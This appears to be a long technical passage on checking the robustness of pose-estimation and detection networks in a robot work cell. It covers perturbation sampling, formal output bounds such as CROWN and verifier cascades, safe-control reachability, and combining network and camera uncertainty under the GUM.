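Rotating the input may work less well for people than for blood vessels, which look similar in any orientation. A pose network trained on upright people can fail on an image rotated by 90°, and we can infer little from that failure about the original frame. Mirroring is safer, provided the program swaps the left and right wrists afterwards. Rahman and colleagues describe an early monitor of this kind. It uses the "mirror error", the difference between the part positions predicted in an image and in its mirror image, which correlated strongly with the true error. Manoharan and colleagues leave out geometric changes because they want to measure stability under changes of appearance.

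When somebody really knocks the camera, every joint position shifts relative to the robot arm. In the simulated knock, step 4 undoes the movement and cancels this shift. The method therefore tests whether the network can handle a displaced image, but not whether the camera is still at the position the controller uses.

Changes to the whole image may also miss a problem with one object. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sahu, Sural and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the colour of each detected object and leaves the background alone. In the cell, this could reveal that the network detects a blue sleeve against the grey bench but misses a grey one. Recolouring works less well for skin and hair, which can take on unrealistic colours, so Sahu and colleagues used an image generator to create new pedestrians when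 preparing training images.

Many other perturbations are possible. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) kept 32 types after selecting for relevance to driving. It lists as open questions how to tune their intensity and how effective they are for the time they take. None of the changes above can reveal a wrist hidden by the gripper. If the network guesses the wrist's position from the elbow and shoulder, it may make nearly the same guess for every perturbed copy of the image.

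### Choosing the size

Perturbations that are too small leave the signal near zero in good and bad frames alike, while perturbations that are too large change the output in almost every frame and keep the arm moving slowly. Kielhöfer and colleagues criticise the usual measure, the share of images on which a network is robust at a fixed radius, because it depends so heavily on the radius. In their hypothetical example, the same network is robust on 95% of images at a radius of 0.44 and on 8% at a radius of 2.

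One proposed method is to find the critical radius for each image, which is the largest perturbation radius at which the label still cannot change. The user then chooses an acceptable failure rate, say 5%, and reports the radius that all but 5% of the images tolerate. Because the estimate needs about 100 to 200 images with known critical radii, it should be made while preparing the cell, not in its control loop.

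At run time, an engineer could apply this idea to a perturbation with a single setting, such as brightness. The program would darken the image in steps until the label changes, then report that step. A label that stays the same after a 40% loss of light is more robust than one that changes at 3%, but a fixed test at 10% would show only that the first passed and the second failed.

If the perturbation size has to be fixed, it should be based on recordings made in the robot cell. For example, if 99% of the brightness changes within a work shift are smaller than 15%, 15% is a defensible limit, and the engineer can document where it came from.

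### Test-time augmentation

Machine-learning researchers have long used nearly the same procedure, called test-time augmentation. Augmentation usually means adding altered images to the training data, but test-time augmentation alters the images that the trained network processes. Many researchers average the outputs to improve accuracy. They can also use the spread of those outputs as an uncertainty signal without running the network again.

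In *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction*, Jonkers, Duchateau and colleagues (2025) discuss perturbing the input for a task similar to finding joints, marking anatomical landmarks in medical images. The perturbations can be spatial, such as stretching the image, or change its intensity, such as adding noise. Jonkers and colleagues expect the method to miss some of the uncertainty in the data, for instance when human experts disagree about where a landmark is. The same problem arises with a wrist under a thick glove, since the people who labelled the training images had to guess where the joint was.

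For object detection, Sahu and colleagues recoloured the detected objects in 1,484 street images and reran the detector. The height of the box varied about 11 times as much for false detections as for correct ones, and the confidence score about 4 times as much. They combined the two variances into one number and discarded detections above a threshold, which removed 32% of the false detections and kept 95% of the correct ones. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because they tuned the weights on the same test images.

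The 5% is 163 real objects that the filter discarded because their detections were unstable. Such errors matter more in a robot cell than on these street images, because if one of the discarded objects were the worker, the controller would treat the bench as empty. A high spread should therefore slow the arm, and the filter should never discard a detected person.

Manoharan and colleagues tried to judge which of two detectors does better on a given image without knowing the right answer. Their score matched the true ranking in 95% of cases, counting only the 130 of 1,000 images where both the score and the true accuracy clearly favoured one detector. For a pair in which one detector had far less training than the other, the score matched the true ranking in 73% of cases. Their simplified model shows where this approach fails. If a detector is right on each perturbed copy of an image with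 probability p, independently of the other copies, its results on two copies agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 82% whether the detector is right nine times in ten or wrong nine times in ten.

Newer pose networks can estimate a spread without processing perturbed copies of the input. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) adds small output layers to a trained pose network and trains them to predict a distribution for each joint, leaving the network's joint positions unchanged. Thumm and colleagues rescaled a spread of this kind, which they propagate from the two camera images through the triangulation. This is much faster than perturbing the input, but like a confidence score, such a spread can be misleading on unfamiliar images.

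### How many copies

Suppose a classifier gives the same label in all n copies. If a share p of all possible copies would change the label, the chance of seeing no change in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest share that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If none of 300 copies change, the upper bound is 1%, and if none of 3,000 change, it is 0.1%. If 3 of the 300 change, the bound rises to about 2.6%.

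A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame for all of this, and the example cell's 25 frames a second leave 40. Manoharan and colleagues ran their nine copies one after another on an Nvidia A100, a graphics processor for data centres, and needed a median of 265 milliseconds per image, or about 29 milliseconds per copy. The last column of the table uses this rate to estimate the time for other numbers of copies.

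| Copies without a change | 95% upper bound | Time available per copy at 30 frames a second | Total time at 29 ms per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3.3 ms | 0.3 s |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.1 ms | 0.9 s |
| 300 | 1% | 0.11 ms | 9 s |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 ms | 88 s |

Batching and smaller networks speed up processing a lot, but are unlikely to do so by a factor of several hundred. Sahu and colleagues reached 5 frames a second with the largest version of their detector and expect lighter versions to be faster. If the cell's network needed 1 millisecond per stereo pair, it could process about 30 copies between two frames, and the best possible bound would be near 10%. Processing more copies would delay the controller's reaction, so the robot would have to keep farther from people.

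Pooling ten copies from each of 30 frames gives 300 copies in one second. If none of them changes the label, the 1% bound applies to the average over that second, not to the latest frame alone. The network may have been stable for 29 frames and erratic in the last one, when the worker's hand entered the tray.

The bound also depends on the formula used. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) lists several estimators that combine random sampling with general-purpose inequalities, including Hoeffding's. In its plain form, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 7% after 300 copies without a change, and it takes about 15,000 copies to reach 1%. The exact formula above gives a tighter bound when changes are rare.

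Offline tests have no such time limit. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) say a single robustness test takes thousands of runs of the network, and *BaB-prob* (2025) draws 100,000 samples for each probability it estimates. Sampling on that scale works well. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that RoMA, which estimates statistically how often perturbations change a network's output, came within 1% of the exact probabilities on networks small enough for an exact count. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) reports about 8 minutes per run, still about 14,500 times the gap between two frames.

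A few copies are more informative for joint positions than for labels. As with repeated camera readings, ten copies determine a standard deviation to within about 24%, which is enough to tell a spread of 5 mm from one of 50 mm. Rare jumps, however, are no easier to find in joint positions than in labels. If the network confuses the left and right wrists in 2% of copies, ten copies will contain no such confusion 82% of the time. It is probably sensible to run thousands of copies on recorded frames to find which perturbations cause problems, then use the 10 or 30 copies at run time to test those.

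### What random copies miss

A bound of 1% still allows many errors. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the possible perturbations of a frame makes the estimated wrist position jump by half a metre. The probability that none of 300 randomly perturbed copies shows this error is 97%, and with 3,000 copies it is still 74%. If real disturbances were distributed like the simulated ones and every frame were this fragile, the error would occur about nine times in an hour's 90,000 image pairs.

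Random noise is also a weak test because its effects on the estimated wrist position mostly cancel. For very small changes, the estimate shifts roughly in proportion to the change in each pixel, and independent noise makes some pixels shift it left and others right. A perturbation of the same overall size that made every pixel shift the estimate in the same direction would move it √307,200, or about 554, times as far as typical noise does. If noise moves the estimate by 0.1 mm, this worst case could move it by more than 5 cm.

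Chance will practically never produce an exact adversarial pattern, and Mangal and colleagues argue that a system without attackers can ignore inputs that unlikely. This is reasonable for pixel noise, but less so for the arm's shadow or a reflection sliding across the bench, which change thousands of neighbouring pixels together. Independent noise never looks like either, however many copies of the image the computer perturbs.

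Importance sampling makes rare failures easier to find. The program draws suspicious perturbations more often than they occur in practice and gives each one less weight in the result. If it draws the bad ones in the example 100 times as often, about 3 of 300 copies will hit them. Each hit counts for a hundredth, so the estimate comes out at the correct 1 in 10,000. However, the program must know which perturbations are suspicious. Mangal and colleagues propose to find the suspicious regions first, using a technique from program analysis that encloses every input that could violate the condition, but they give no results for their algorithm. Other estimators follow the network's gradients towards inputs that change the output most, but computing gradients takes longer than the control loop allows.

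For perturbations with only one or two settings, an evenly spaced grid can replace random draws. For example, 21 brightness factors evenly spaced between 0.9 and 1.1 are 0.01 apart, so they can miss a failure only if it occupies a band narrower than 0.01. But four settings with 21 steps each already make 194,481 combinations, and a grid is impossible for independent noise in 307,200 pixels. Ruling out the worst case for such noise requires a computed bound on the output.

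## Bounding the network's output with guarantees

A computed bound covers every perturbation within the radius, including patterns that randomly perturbed copies of the image would almost never contain. A program calculates limits on the output from the network's weights. If the calculation is correct, it might prove, for example, that changing each pixel by up to 2 grey levels cannot move the estimated wrist position by more than 12 mm. However, the real worst case may be only 3 mm, and calculating a bound closer to it takes more computing time.

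### The margin rule

The cheapest guarantee is a single division. Suppose a classifier gives "hand in the tray" a score of 5 and "tray clear" a score of 3, so the top score leads by a margin m of 2. Suppose also that the difference between the two scores has a Lipschitz constant L of 8, so it changes by at most 8 times the distance between two inputs. A perturbation can change the label only if it wipes out the whole lead, which takes a distance of at least

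m / L = 2 / 8 = 0.25

The label therefore cannot change within a radius of 0.25. With more than two labels, the engineer calculates a radius for each competing label and keeps the smallest. An estimated joint position has no competing labels, so the guarantee is that it moves by at most L times the perturbation radius.

Finding L is difficult. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, bound each layer's constant by the largest singular value of its weight matrix, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Multiplying the constants of all layers gives a valid constant for the whole network. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) uses Lipschitz constants to certify individual outputs with little computation while the network is in use. A proof about the certifier's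 code rules out false certificates from rounding errors.

The product is often far too large, because the input one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. If each of ten layers contributed an excess factor of 2, L would be 1,024 times too large and the certified radius 1,024 times too small.

Even a correct radius may cover only tiny changes to an image. If 0.25 is the Euclidean distance between two 640 × 480 images with pixel values from 0 to 1, spreading it evenly over all 307,200 pixels changes each by about 0.12 grey levels out of 255. Camera noise of one or two grey levels is well outside that radius.

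### Interval bounds and linear bounds

A tighter method follows the range of every value inside the network for the current input. This toy network has two inputs, two hidden values and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

y = h₂ − h₁

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For the input (1, 0.5), the hidden values h₁ and h₂ are 0.5 and 1.5, so y is 1. If each input can change by at most 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Then h₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and h₂ between 1.3 and 1.7. The lowest possible y appears to be 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and the highest 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4, so the interval bound is [0.6, 1.4].

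The network cannot reach 0.6, because x₁ would have to be both 0.9 in the formula for h₂ and 1.1 in the formula for h₁. Interval bounds treat the two hidden values as independent even though both depend on the same inputs, and in a deep network this error builds up from layer to layer.

Linear bounds avoid the problem by keeping each hidden value as a formula in the inputs. Both sums stay positive here, so h₁ is exactly x₁ − x₂ and h₂ is exactly x₁ + x₂. Subtracting h₁ from h₂ cancels x₁ and leaves y = 2x₂, whose exact range is [0.8, 1.2].

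It gets harder when the input to a ReLU can be positive or negative. If each input can change by 0.3, x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, and no single straight line describes h₁. CROWN, the method that gave its name to a family of verification programs, encloses the ReLU between two lines. For an input z between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, these are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), with α between 0 and 1

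With α = 1, h₁ lies between x₁ − x₂ and 0.917 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1). Putting both lines into the formula for y gives [0.35, 1.6], which is slightly too wide.

| Largest change per input | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0.6, 1.4] | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.8, 1.2] |
| 0.3 | [−0.2, 2.1] | [0.35, 1.6] | [0.4, 1.6] |

Suppose y is the score for "hand in the tray" minus the score for "tray clear", so the label changes when y falls below zero. For input changes of up to 0.3, the linear bounds rule out a change of label, but the interval bounds and the margin rule do not. If distance is measured as the largest change in any input, each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the margin rule uses their product, 4, as the constant for the whole network. When y is 1, this gives a radius of 0.25. The network's true constant is 2, so the true radius is 0.5.

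*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the newer members of the family. α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to adjust slopes such as α until the bounds are as tight as possible. β-CROWN also splits the problem into cases. In the toy network, it would treat x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 separately. The ReLU is a straight line in each case, and the two cases together give the exact range of [0.4, 1.6]. But every further split can double the number of cases, so 20 undecided ReLUs can produce more than a million.

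### Trying the cheap checks first

Most frames probably do not need the expensive methods. Mangal and Pasareanu (2022), in *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness*, propose running several checkers in sequence while the system operates:

1. An over-approximate checker, such as interval bounds, allows for more outputs than the network can produce. If even these are acceptable, the frame passes.
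2. An under-approximate checker covers only some of the possible perturbations. Any violation it finds is real, so the frame fails.
3. An exact checker decides the remaining frames.

Mangal and Pasareanu include the exact checker to prevent unnecessary alarms, because resorting to a fail-safe is highly undesirable in an autonomous system. They report that the cascade rarely needed the exact checker in their two case studies.

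However, a controller has a deadline for every frame, so a low average checking time is not enough. Suppose the exact checker takes a minute and one frame in 1,000 needs it. At 25 frames a second, such a frame arrives every 40 seconds, so the checker falls further behind with each one. A cascade in the example cell would need a time limit, after which the controller treats the frame as unstable and slows the arm. This would bring back some of the unnecessary alarms that the exact checker was meant to prevent.

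The same idea saves time offline. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) tested a network on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The slower of two verifiers took 156 minutes and certified 22% of the images as robust. Running the faster one first cut the time to 72 minutes and raised the share to 36%. The slower verifier should have certified every image that the faster one did, but its calculation often failed to converge. At most 48% of the images could have been robust, so up to 12% remained undecided.

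For joint positions, two quick checks limit the worst-case movement of the estimate. A search for perturbations gives a lower limit, and a computed bound gives an upper limit. With a tolerance of 10 mm, a frame passes if the search finds a perturbation that moves the estimated wrist position by 6 mm and the bound is 9 mm, because the worst case lies between the two. If the search finds a movement of 14 mm, the frame fails and no bound is needed. If the search finds 6 mm and the bound is 400 mm, the frame is undecided, and only a tighter bound or a perturbation that moves the wrist estimate by more than 10 mm can settle it.

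All the checkers in a cascade must examine the same network. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) shows that certificates can be false when a system combines several networks and uses the first one that certifies its own answer. For example, network A may certify "tray clear" for the current image. For a slightly darker image within the certified radius, A may still answer "tray clear" but fail to certify it, so the system uses network B, which certifies "hand in the tray". The system's answer has then changed within the radius A certified, even though each certificate was correct for its own network.

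### Network sizes and computing times

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks, and its 2026 benchmarks give a good idea of what researchers now attempt. Each time below is either the limit or the average time allowed for one check, including the search for a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time allowed per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | about 2 minutes on average |
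| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet, image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet16, image classification | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average |

100 seconds is 2,500 times the 40 milliseconds that the example cell has per frame. The cell's two grey images have 614,400 pixels in total, four times as many inputs as the largest network in the table takes and 200 times as many as the CIFAR-100 networks take.

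The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Ladner and colleagues awarded no points for speed, so developers had no reason to make their tools finish early. The organisers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark also removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, leaving only harder ones. But parameter counts can make verification look more advanced than it is. Some of the VGGNet16 tests change a single pixel, which is a much smaller problem than changing all 150,528 input values.

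Interval bounds are fast enough for a control loop. A program can carry the centre and half-width of each range through the network in about the time it takes to run the network twice. If the cell's network needs 1 millisecond per stereo pair, the bounds would take about 2 milliseconds. But for an ordinary deep network the bounds are usually far too wide, so the robot could almost never use the guarantees it computes for each frame.

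### Moving the camera instead of the pixels

All the bounds so far let each pixel change independently. In *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, Liu (2023) argues that a more practical requirement for a network that estimates an object's pose is a bounded error when the camera moves or the lighting changes.

Pixel bounds handle camera motion poorly. In the example cell, turning the camera by 0.1° shifts the image by about one pixel. Where a dark sleeve with a grey level of 50 meets a bench with a grey level of 200, that shift can change a pixel by 150 levels. A perturbation radius large enough to include this change would allow every other pixel to change by 150 levels too. The set would then contain images that look nothing like the scene, and no useful bound on the wrist position could hold for all of them.

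The program should therefore treat the camera angle as the input and calculate each pixel from it, which leaves one unknown per image instead of 307,200. The simplest approach divides the range of angles into slices, finds the lowest and highest value of each pixel within a slice, and passes these ranges to an ordinary verifier. To keep the change below one grey level, a slice near the edge of the sleeve could cover at most 1/150 of a pixel of motion. A range of one pixel in either direction would need 300 such slices, and turning the camera about three axes would need 27 million combinations. Linear bounds that express each pixel as a function of the angle can use wider slices because they account for all the pixels moving together.

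Turning a camera about the centre of its lens moves every point in the image in a predictable way. The effect of shifting it sideways is harder to predict, because near objects move further across the image than distant ones. If the camera shifts by 1 mm, a wrist 2 m away moves by 0.3 pixels and a gripper 1 m away by 0.6. Calculating these movements requires a three-dimensional model of the scene, including surfaces that the gripper hid before the shift. An engineer can model a fixed bench in advance, but the model of the worker's body has to come from the same measurements whose errors are in question.

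As with sampled copies, the program also has to undo the image shift in the output before it bounds how far the wrist moved.

Metaroom is the VNN-COMP benchmark for verification under camera motion. It has 100 networks, each with 5,376 inputs and between 466,000 and 7.4 million parameters, and allows an average of about three and a half minutes per check. Such verification is therefore feasible for small images, but it should be done while the cell is being prepared, not in its control loop.

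### From a bounded position to a safe motion

A limit on the wrist's position matters only if the arm can stay safe despite it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, a proposal for the DATE conference on electronic design, connect the two in one calculation:

1. Set a limit on how far each pixel may be from its true value.
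2. Compute the range of the network's output. The program starts with intervals, tightens them with linear constraints, and then refines selected neurons using only a few preceding layers to save time.
3. Take the largest possible distance between the estimated state and the true one as the estimation error η.
4. Calculate every state that the system could reach within a fixed number of time steps, and check that all of them are safe.

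For a linear system, the last step repeats one formula:

Xₖ₊₁ = (A + BK)Xₖ ⊕ (−BK)[−η, η] ⊕ EW

Xₖ is the set of possible states at step k. A describes how the state changes on its own, B how the control input affects it, and K how the controller reacts to the estimated state. W is the set of possible outside disturbances, and E converts them into changes in the state. ⊕ adds every element of one set to every element of the other.

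Suppose the arm should keep a fixed gap to the worker's hand, and its controller corrects 20% of the estimated deviation from that gap at each step. The deviation is now at most 20 mm, the estimate is off by at most 30 mm, and the hand moves by at most 5 mm per step. After one step, the deviation is at most 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 + 5 = 27 mm. This bound rises to 49.1 mm after eight steps and 50.3 mm after nine. With a 50 mm limit, the arm passes a check over eight steps but fails one over nine, so the check must cover enough steps for the arm to stop completely.

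Wang and colleagues tested the two halves of their method separately, partly because the full method was not yet efficient enough. They tested the first half on a small network that outputs a number near 0 for even handwritten digits and near 1 for odd ones, allowing each pixel to change by 0.01. In one version of the network, the error bounds averaged about ±0.1 over 100 images but reached ±0.29 for the worst image, more than half the distance from 0 or 1 to a decision boundary at 0.5. Wang and colleagues think the large values probably come from pessimistic bounds rather than from the network.

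The second half used a simulated electric motor with a given estimation error. All four controllers would eventually bring the motor to rest, but one failed the safety check over the next 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds. Another passed with an estimation error of 0.05 but failed at 0.1. An engineer could use the check to find the largest error that a controller tolerates, then look for a network whose error stays below it.

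*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a similar check that runs during operation. A certificate here is a function, often itself a neural network, whose values are meant to show that a controller is safe. At each time step, a monitor computes a set containing all the states the system could reach within a limited time horizon and verifies the certificate on that set. If verification fails, the monitor can trigger a fail-safe before the system leaves the certified region. The method verifies control rather than perception, so the example cell would still need a separate bound on the joint positions.

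### A bound on change is not a bound on error

Wang and colleagues assume that the network is perfectly accurate when its input is undisturbed. Without that assumption, the calculation bounds how far the output can move but not how wrong it is. As with sampling, a jacket that the network mistakes for the worker can pass the check, because CROWN might correctly prove that no small perturbation moves the jacket's "wrist" by more than 2 mm.

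Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh try to bound the error itself. They assume that the true answer is also a function of the input and that this function has a known Lipschitz constant. Suppose the network and the true function both have the constant L, and the current input lies at a distance d from the nearest training example. Between the two inputs, the true answer can change by at most Ld, and so can the network's output. If the network was off by at most e on the training example, then

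error ≤ Ld + Ld + e = 2Ld + e

The bound grows as the input moves away from the training data, which Ataei and colleagues call distance awareness. Their own method, K-DAREK, gives a tighter bound. It uses a network that ends in splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces that join at fixed points called knots. The knots come from training data, so the error at each knot is known, and the Lipschitz constants limit how much the error can grow between them.

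Such a bound can cover a feature that is missing from the training data. In one experiment, Ataei and colleagues place a hump 10 units high in the middle of a curve and remove all training points within 3 units of its peak. The hump's steepest slope is about 3. If that limit is known, the bound allows the curve to rise by about 9 units between the edge of the gap and its middle, which covers the actual rise of less than 7. A method that estimates uncertainty only from the available data could assign high confidence to a smooth line that misses the hump.

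Everything depends on knowing L. In practice, Ataei and colleagues estimate it from the training data, and they tested what happens when it is too low. Their network learned a wave between −10 and 10 with some noise added:

| Share of the estimated L used | Average bound | Points with an error above the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.98 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2.32 | 6.6% |
| 10% | 0.52 | 44.5% |

They attribute the remaining 1.5% to the noise. The network's typical error was about 0.58 in all three cases, so the most reliable bound was 15 times the typical error. Even so, this table is a good reason not to lower L just to make the bounds look reasonable.

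Pixel distances are also a poor basis for such a bound. Changing a worker's sleeve from white to blue can produce a very different image even though the wrist is in the same place. Two images of an arm at slightly different depths may be almost identical. In a test that located faces in pictures, the method handled up to 200 inputs, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of pixels in an image. It looks more promising for a later stage, such as forecasting the worker's motion from joint positions, where 13 joints have only 39 coordinates and the distance between two inputs reflects how much the postures differ.

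### When a guarantee is worth its cost

In the example cell, these methods are probably most useful overnight. At 100 seconds per check, one computer can examine 288 recorded frames in eight hours, which is about 11.5 seconds of video. That is too little to cover a work shift, but it is enough to check the frames in which sampling found the largest movements or the hand was closest to the arm. For a network that decides whether the tray is clear, the engineer can repeat the check with different radii. Kielhöfer and colleagues point out that the exact critical radius is hard to determine, so researchers often settle for a lower bound. Each successful check at a larger radius raises this bound, and the engineer can stop when a check finds a counterexample.

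Guarantees are also practical at run time for small networks with few inputs, such as one that predicts from the worker's joint positions whether they will reach for the tray. The engineer should then check that stability is desirable. Liu asks whether such a network should give the same answer for every small change to a person's trajectory. A few centimetres may be the difference between fitting a screw and starting to reach, and the label should change at that point. Forcing the network to ignore such a change would make it easier to certify but its predictions less accurate.

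The way a network is trained can make useful guarantees much easier to obtain later. When Ataei and colleagues stopped limiting the Lipschitz constants during training, the network's accuracy barely changed, but the average error bound grew from about 10 to about 2,400. Their network was tiny and learned a simple curve, so the effect on a pose network could be quite different. The result is still a good reason to choose the verification method before training. Maleki and colleagues also warn that a network trained for one kind of bound can do poorly under another.

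The verifier can contain mistakes. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a correct one. Many verifiers also model the network in exact arithmetic, while the processor in the cell rounds its calculations. Rounding rarely matters much for outputs measured in millimetres, but an engineer should not accept a bound that only just meets the tolerance.

A bound is too loose to use when it would make the controller slow the arm in nearly every frame, whatever the worker does. If the controller can tolerate 10 mm of movement and the bound is usually 300 mm, the guarantee is no more useful than a rule that always keeps the arm slow. The engineer can then choose a network that is easier to certify, spend more computation on tighter bounds for selected frames, or use sampling instead and accept a small probability of missing a failure.

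## Combining the network's robustness with the sensor error

The controller in the example cell needs one uncertainty for the gap between the worker's hand and the robot arm. This uncertainty comes from the camera's measurement error and from the movement of the network's marks when the input changes. Adding the two usually overstates the uncertainty, because both errors rarely reach their full size in the same direction in the same frame. The GUM, which supplied the rules for measuring the camera's error, also has a rule for combining uncertainties.

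### The propagation formula

Suppose a function f calculates a result y from measured values x₁, x₂ and so on. In the example cell, y could be the depth of the wrist, and the measured values could be its positions in the two images. JCGM gives the propagated uncertainty of y as

u²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the second sum includes each pair of values once. The sensitivity coefficient cᵢ is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, or how far y moves per unit of change in xᵢ. If f is a computer program with no simple derivative, the engineer can raise xᵢ by its uncertainty, lower it by the same amount, and take half the difference in y. That gives cᵢu(xᵢ) directly.

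The covariance u(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the product of the two uncertainties and the correlation r between the errors, which is 1 if the errors always move together, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if they always move in opposite directions. JCGM's example is ten 1,000-ohm resistors in series, all calibrated against the same standard with an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. If the standard is off, all ten resistors are off in the same direction, so the uncertainty of the total is 1 ohm, whereas leaving out the covariances would give 0.32 ohm.

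Baek's thesis prints the formula without the factor 2. If two errors of size u always move together, the sum of the two values has an uncertainty of 2u, but the formula without the factor gives 1.73u. The difference between the values has no uncertainty, because the errors cancel, but the same formula gives u. The mistake matters here because stereo depth depends on a difference between two image positions.

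### A worked stereo example

Suppose the sampled perturbations move the wrist's mark in each image by a standard deviation of 1 pixel, independently of each other. The camera adds an independent error of 0.5 pixels to the disparity. All three figures are standard uncertainties, so the disparity has an uncertainty of

√(1² + 1² + 0.5²) = 1.5 pixels

At 2 m, one pixel of disparity corresponds to 55.6 mm of depth, so the uncertainty of the wrist's depth is 83 mm.

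Converting each part to depth first gives 79 mm for the network and 28 mm for the camera. Adding these gives 106 mm, which is 28% too much. The sum would be right only if the two errors always rose and fell together.

By contrast, the engineer has to add hard bounds together, because all the errors could reach their limits at once. If each of the two marks can be off by at most 1 pixel and the camera by at most 0.5, the disparity could be 2.5 pixels too small, and the wrist would then appear 149 mm farther from the camera than it is.

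The engineer often has a limit for each error and knows how frequently the error exceeds it. Suppose the network's error in wrist position exceeds 10 mm in at most 1% of frames, and the camera's error exceeds 28 mm in at most 0.1%. The total error then exceeds 38 mm in at most 1.1% of frames. This bound is cautious, but it holds for any correlation between the two errors and any distribution of either.

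The assumption that the two marks move independently is more doubtful. The same network processes both images, which show the same sleeve from nearly the same angle, so it may place both marks too far towards the elbow. The table shows how the depth uncertainty changes with the correlation between the marks, and how it changes without the factor 2.

| Correlation between the two marks | Depth uncertainty | Without the factor 2 |
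|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 100 mm | 92 mm |
| 0 | 83 mm | 83 mm |
| 0.5 | 62 mm | 74 mm |
| 0.9 | 37 mm | 65 mm |

A positive correlation reduces the uncertainty in depth but increases it in the sideways position, because the sideways position depends on the average of the two marks. Near the middle of the image, the network's share of the sideways uncertainty rises from 2.4 mm for independent marks to 3.2 mm at a correlation of 0.9. A negative correlation might occur when the gripper covers the left edge of the wrist in one image and the right edge in the other, which pushes the marks apart.

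The measured correlation also depends on the perturbations. Adding separate noise to each image makes the marks move almost independently, while darkening both images together probably moves them similarly. The simplest way to preserve the correlation is to triangulate the marks in each perturbed pair of images and use the spread of the resulting depths, because calculating the spread of the left and right marks separately loses the correlation.

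### Monte Carlo propagation

The formula treats f as a straight line around the measured values. In a supplement to the GUM, JCGM (2008) describes a Monte Carlo method for cases where this is not accurate enough:

1. Choose the number of trials, M.
2. Draw M sets of input values from their probability distributions. Inputs that depend on each other need a joint distribution.
3. Calculate the result for each set.
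4. Sort the M results.
5. Take their mean as the estimate and their standard deviation as its uncertainty.
6. Read off an interval that contains the chosen share of the results.

In the stereo example, the two methods differ mainly in the tails. If the disparity error is normally distributed, one reading in 10,000 makes the wrist appear at least 367 mm too far from the camera, but the straight-line formula gives 310 mm. When the wrist is 4 m away, the correct figure is 1.8 m and the formula gives 1.2 m.

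The error in the gap between hand and gripper can be harder to estimate than the error in depth. Suppose the hand is 100 mm beside the gripper at the same height, and the overhead camera misjudges the hand's height by 83 mm. Whether the hand appears too high or too low, the calculated gap is √(100² + 83²) ≈ 130 mm. The sensitivity coefficient for height is zero at the true position, so the propagation formula predicts that height errors have no effect on the gap. In fact, every height error makes the gap look larger than it is.

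At the measured position, the formula instead overestimates the uncertainty. It gives 53 mm for the 130 mm gap, so the lower 95% limit is about 43 mm and the arm might stop unnecessarily. Monte Carlo trials vary the hand's height but hardly change its sideways position, so their smallest gaps cluster near the true 100 mm.

Monte Carlo propagation also works when the joint nearest to the arm changes from one trial to the next, as can happen when the wrist and elbow are about equally close. The distance function has a kink where the nearest joint changes. JCGM requires a smoothly differentiable function for the straight-line formula but only a continuous one for the Monte Carlo method.

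The last step allows a choice of which results to exclude. A symmetric 95% interval excludes 2.5% at each end. A controller needs only a lower limit on the gap, so it can set that limit by excluding the full 5% at the short end.

The number of trials matters most for rare errors. Of 100,000 trials, only about ten lie beyond a 1-in-10,000 limit, so the estimate of that limit is uncertain. Extra trials take little computation because each one repeats only the triangulation and the distance calculation. They do not run the network again, so the movement in its output has to come from the 10 or 30 perturbed copies that the computer had time to process. Even a million draws from 30 values cannot produce one larger than the largest of the 30, unless the engineer assumes a shape for the tail.

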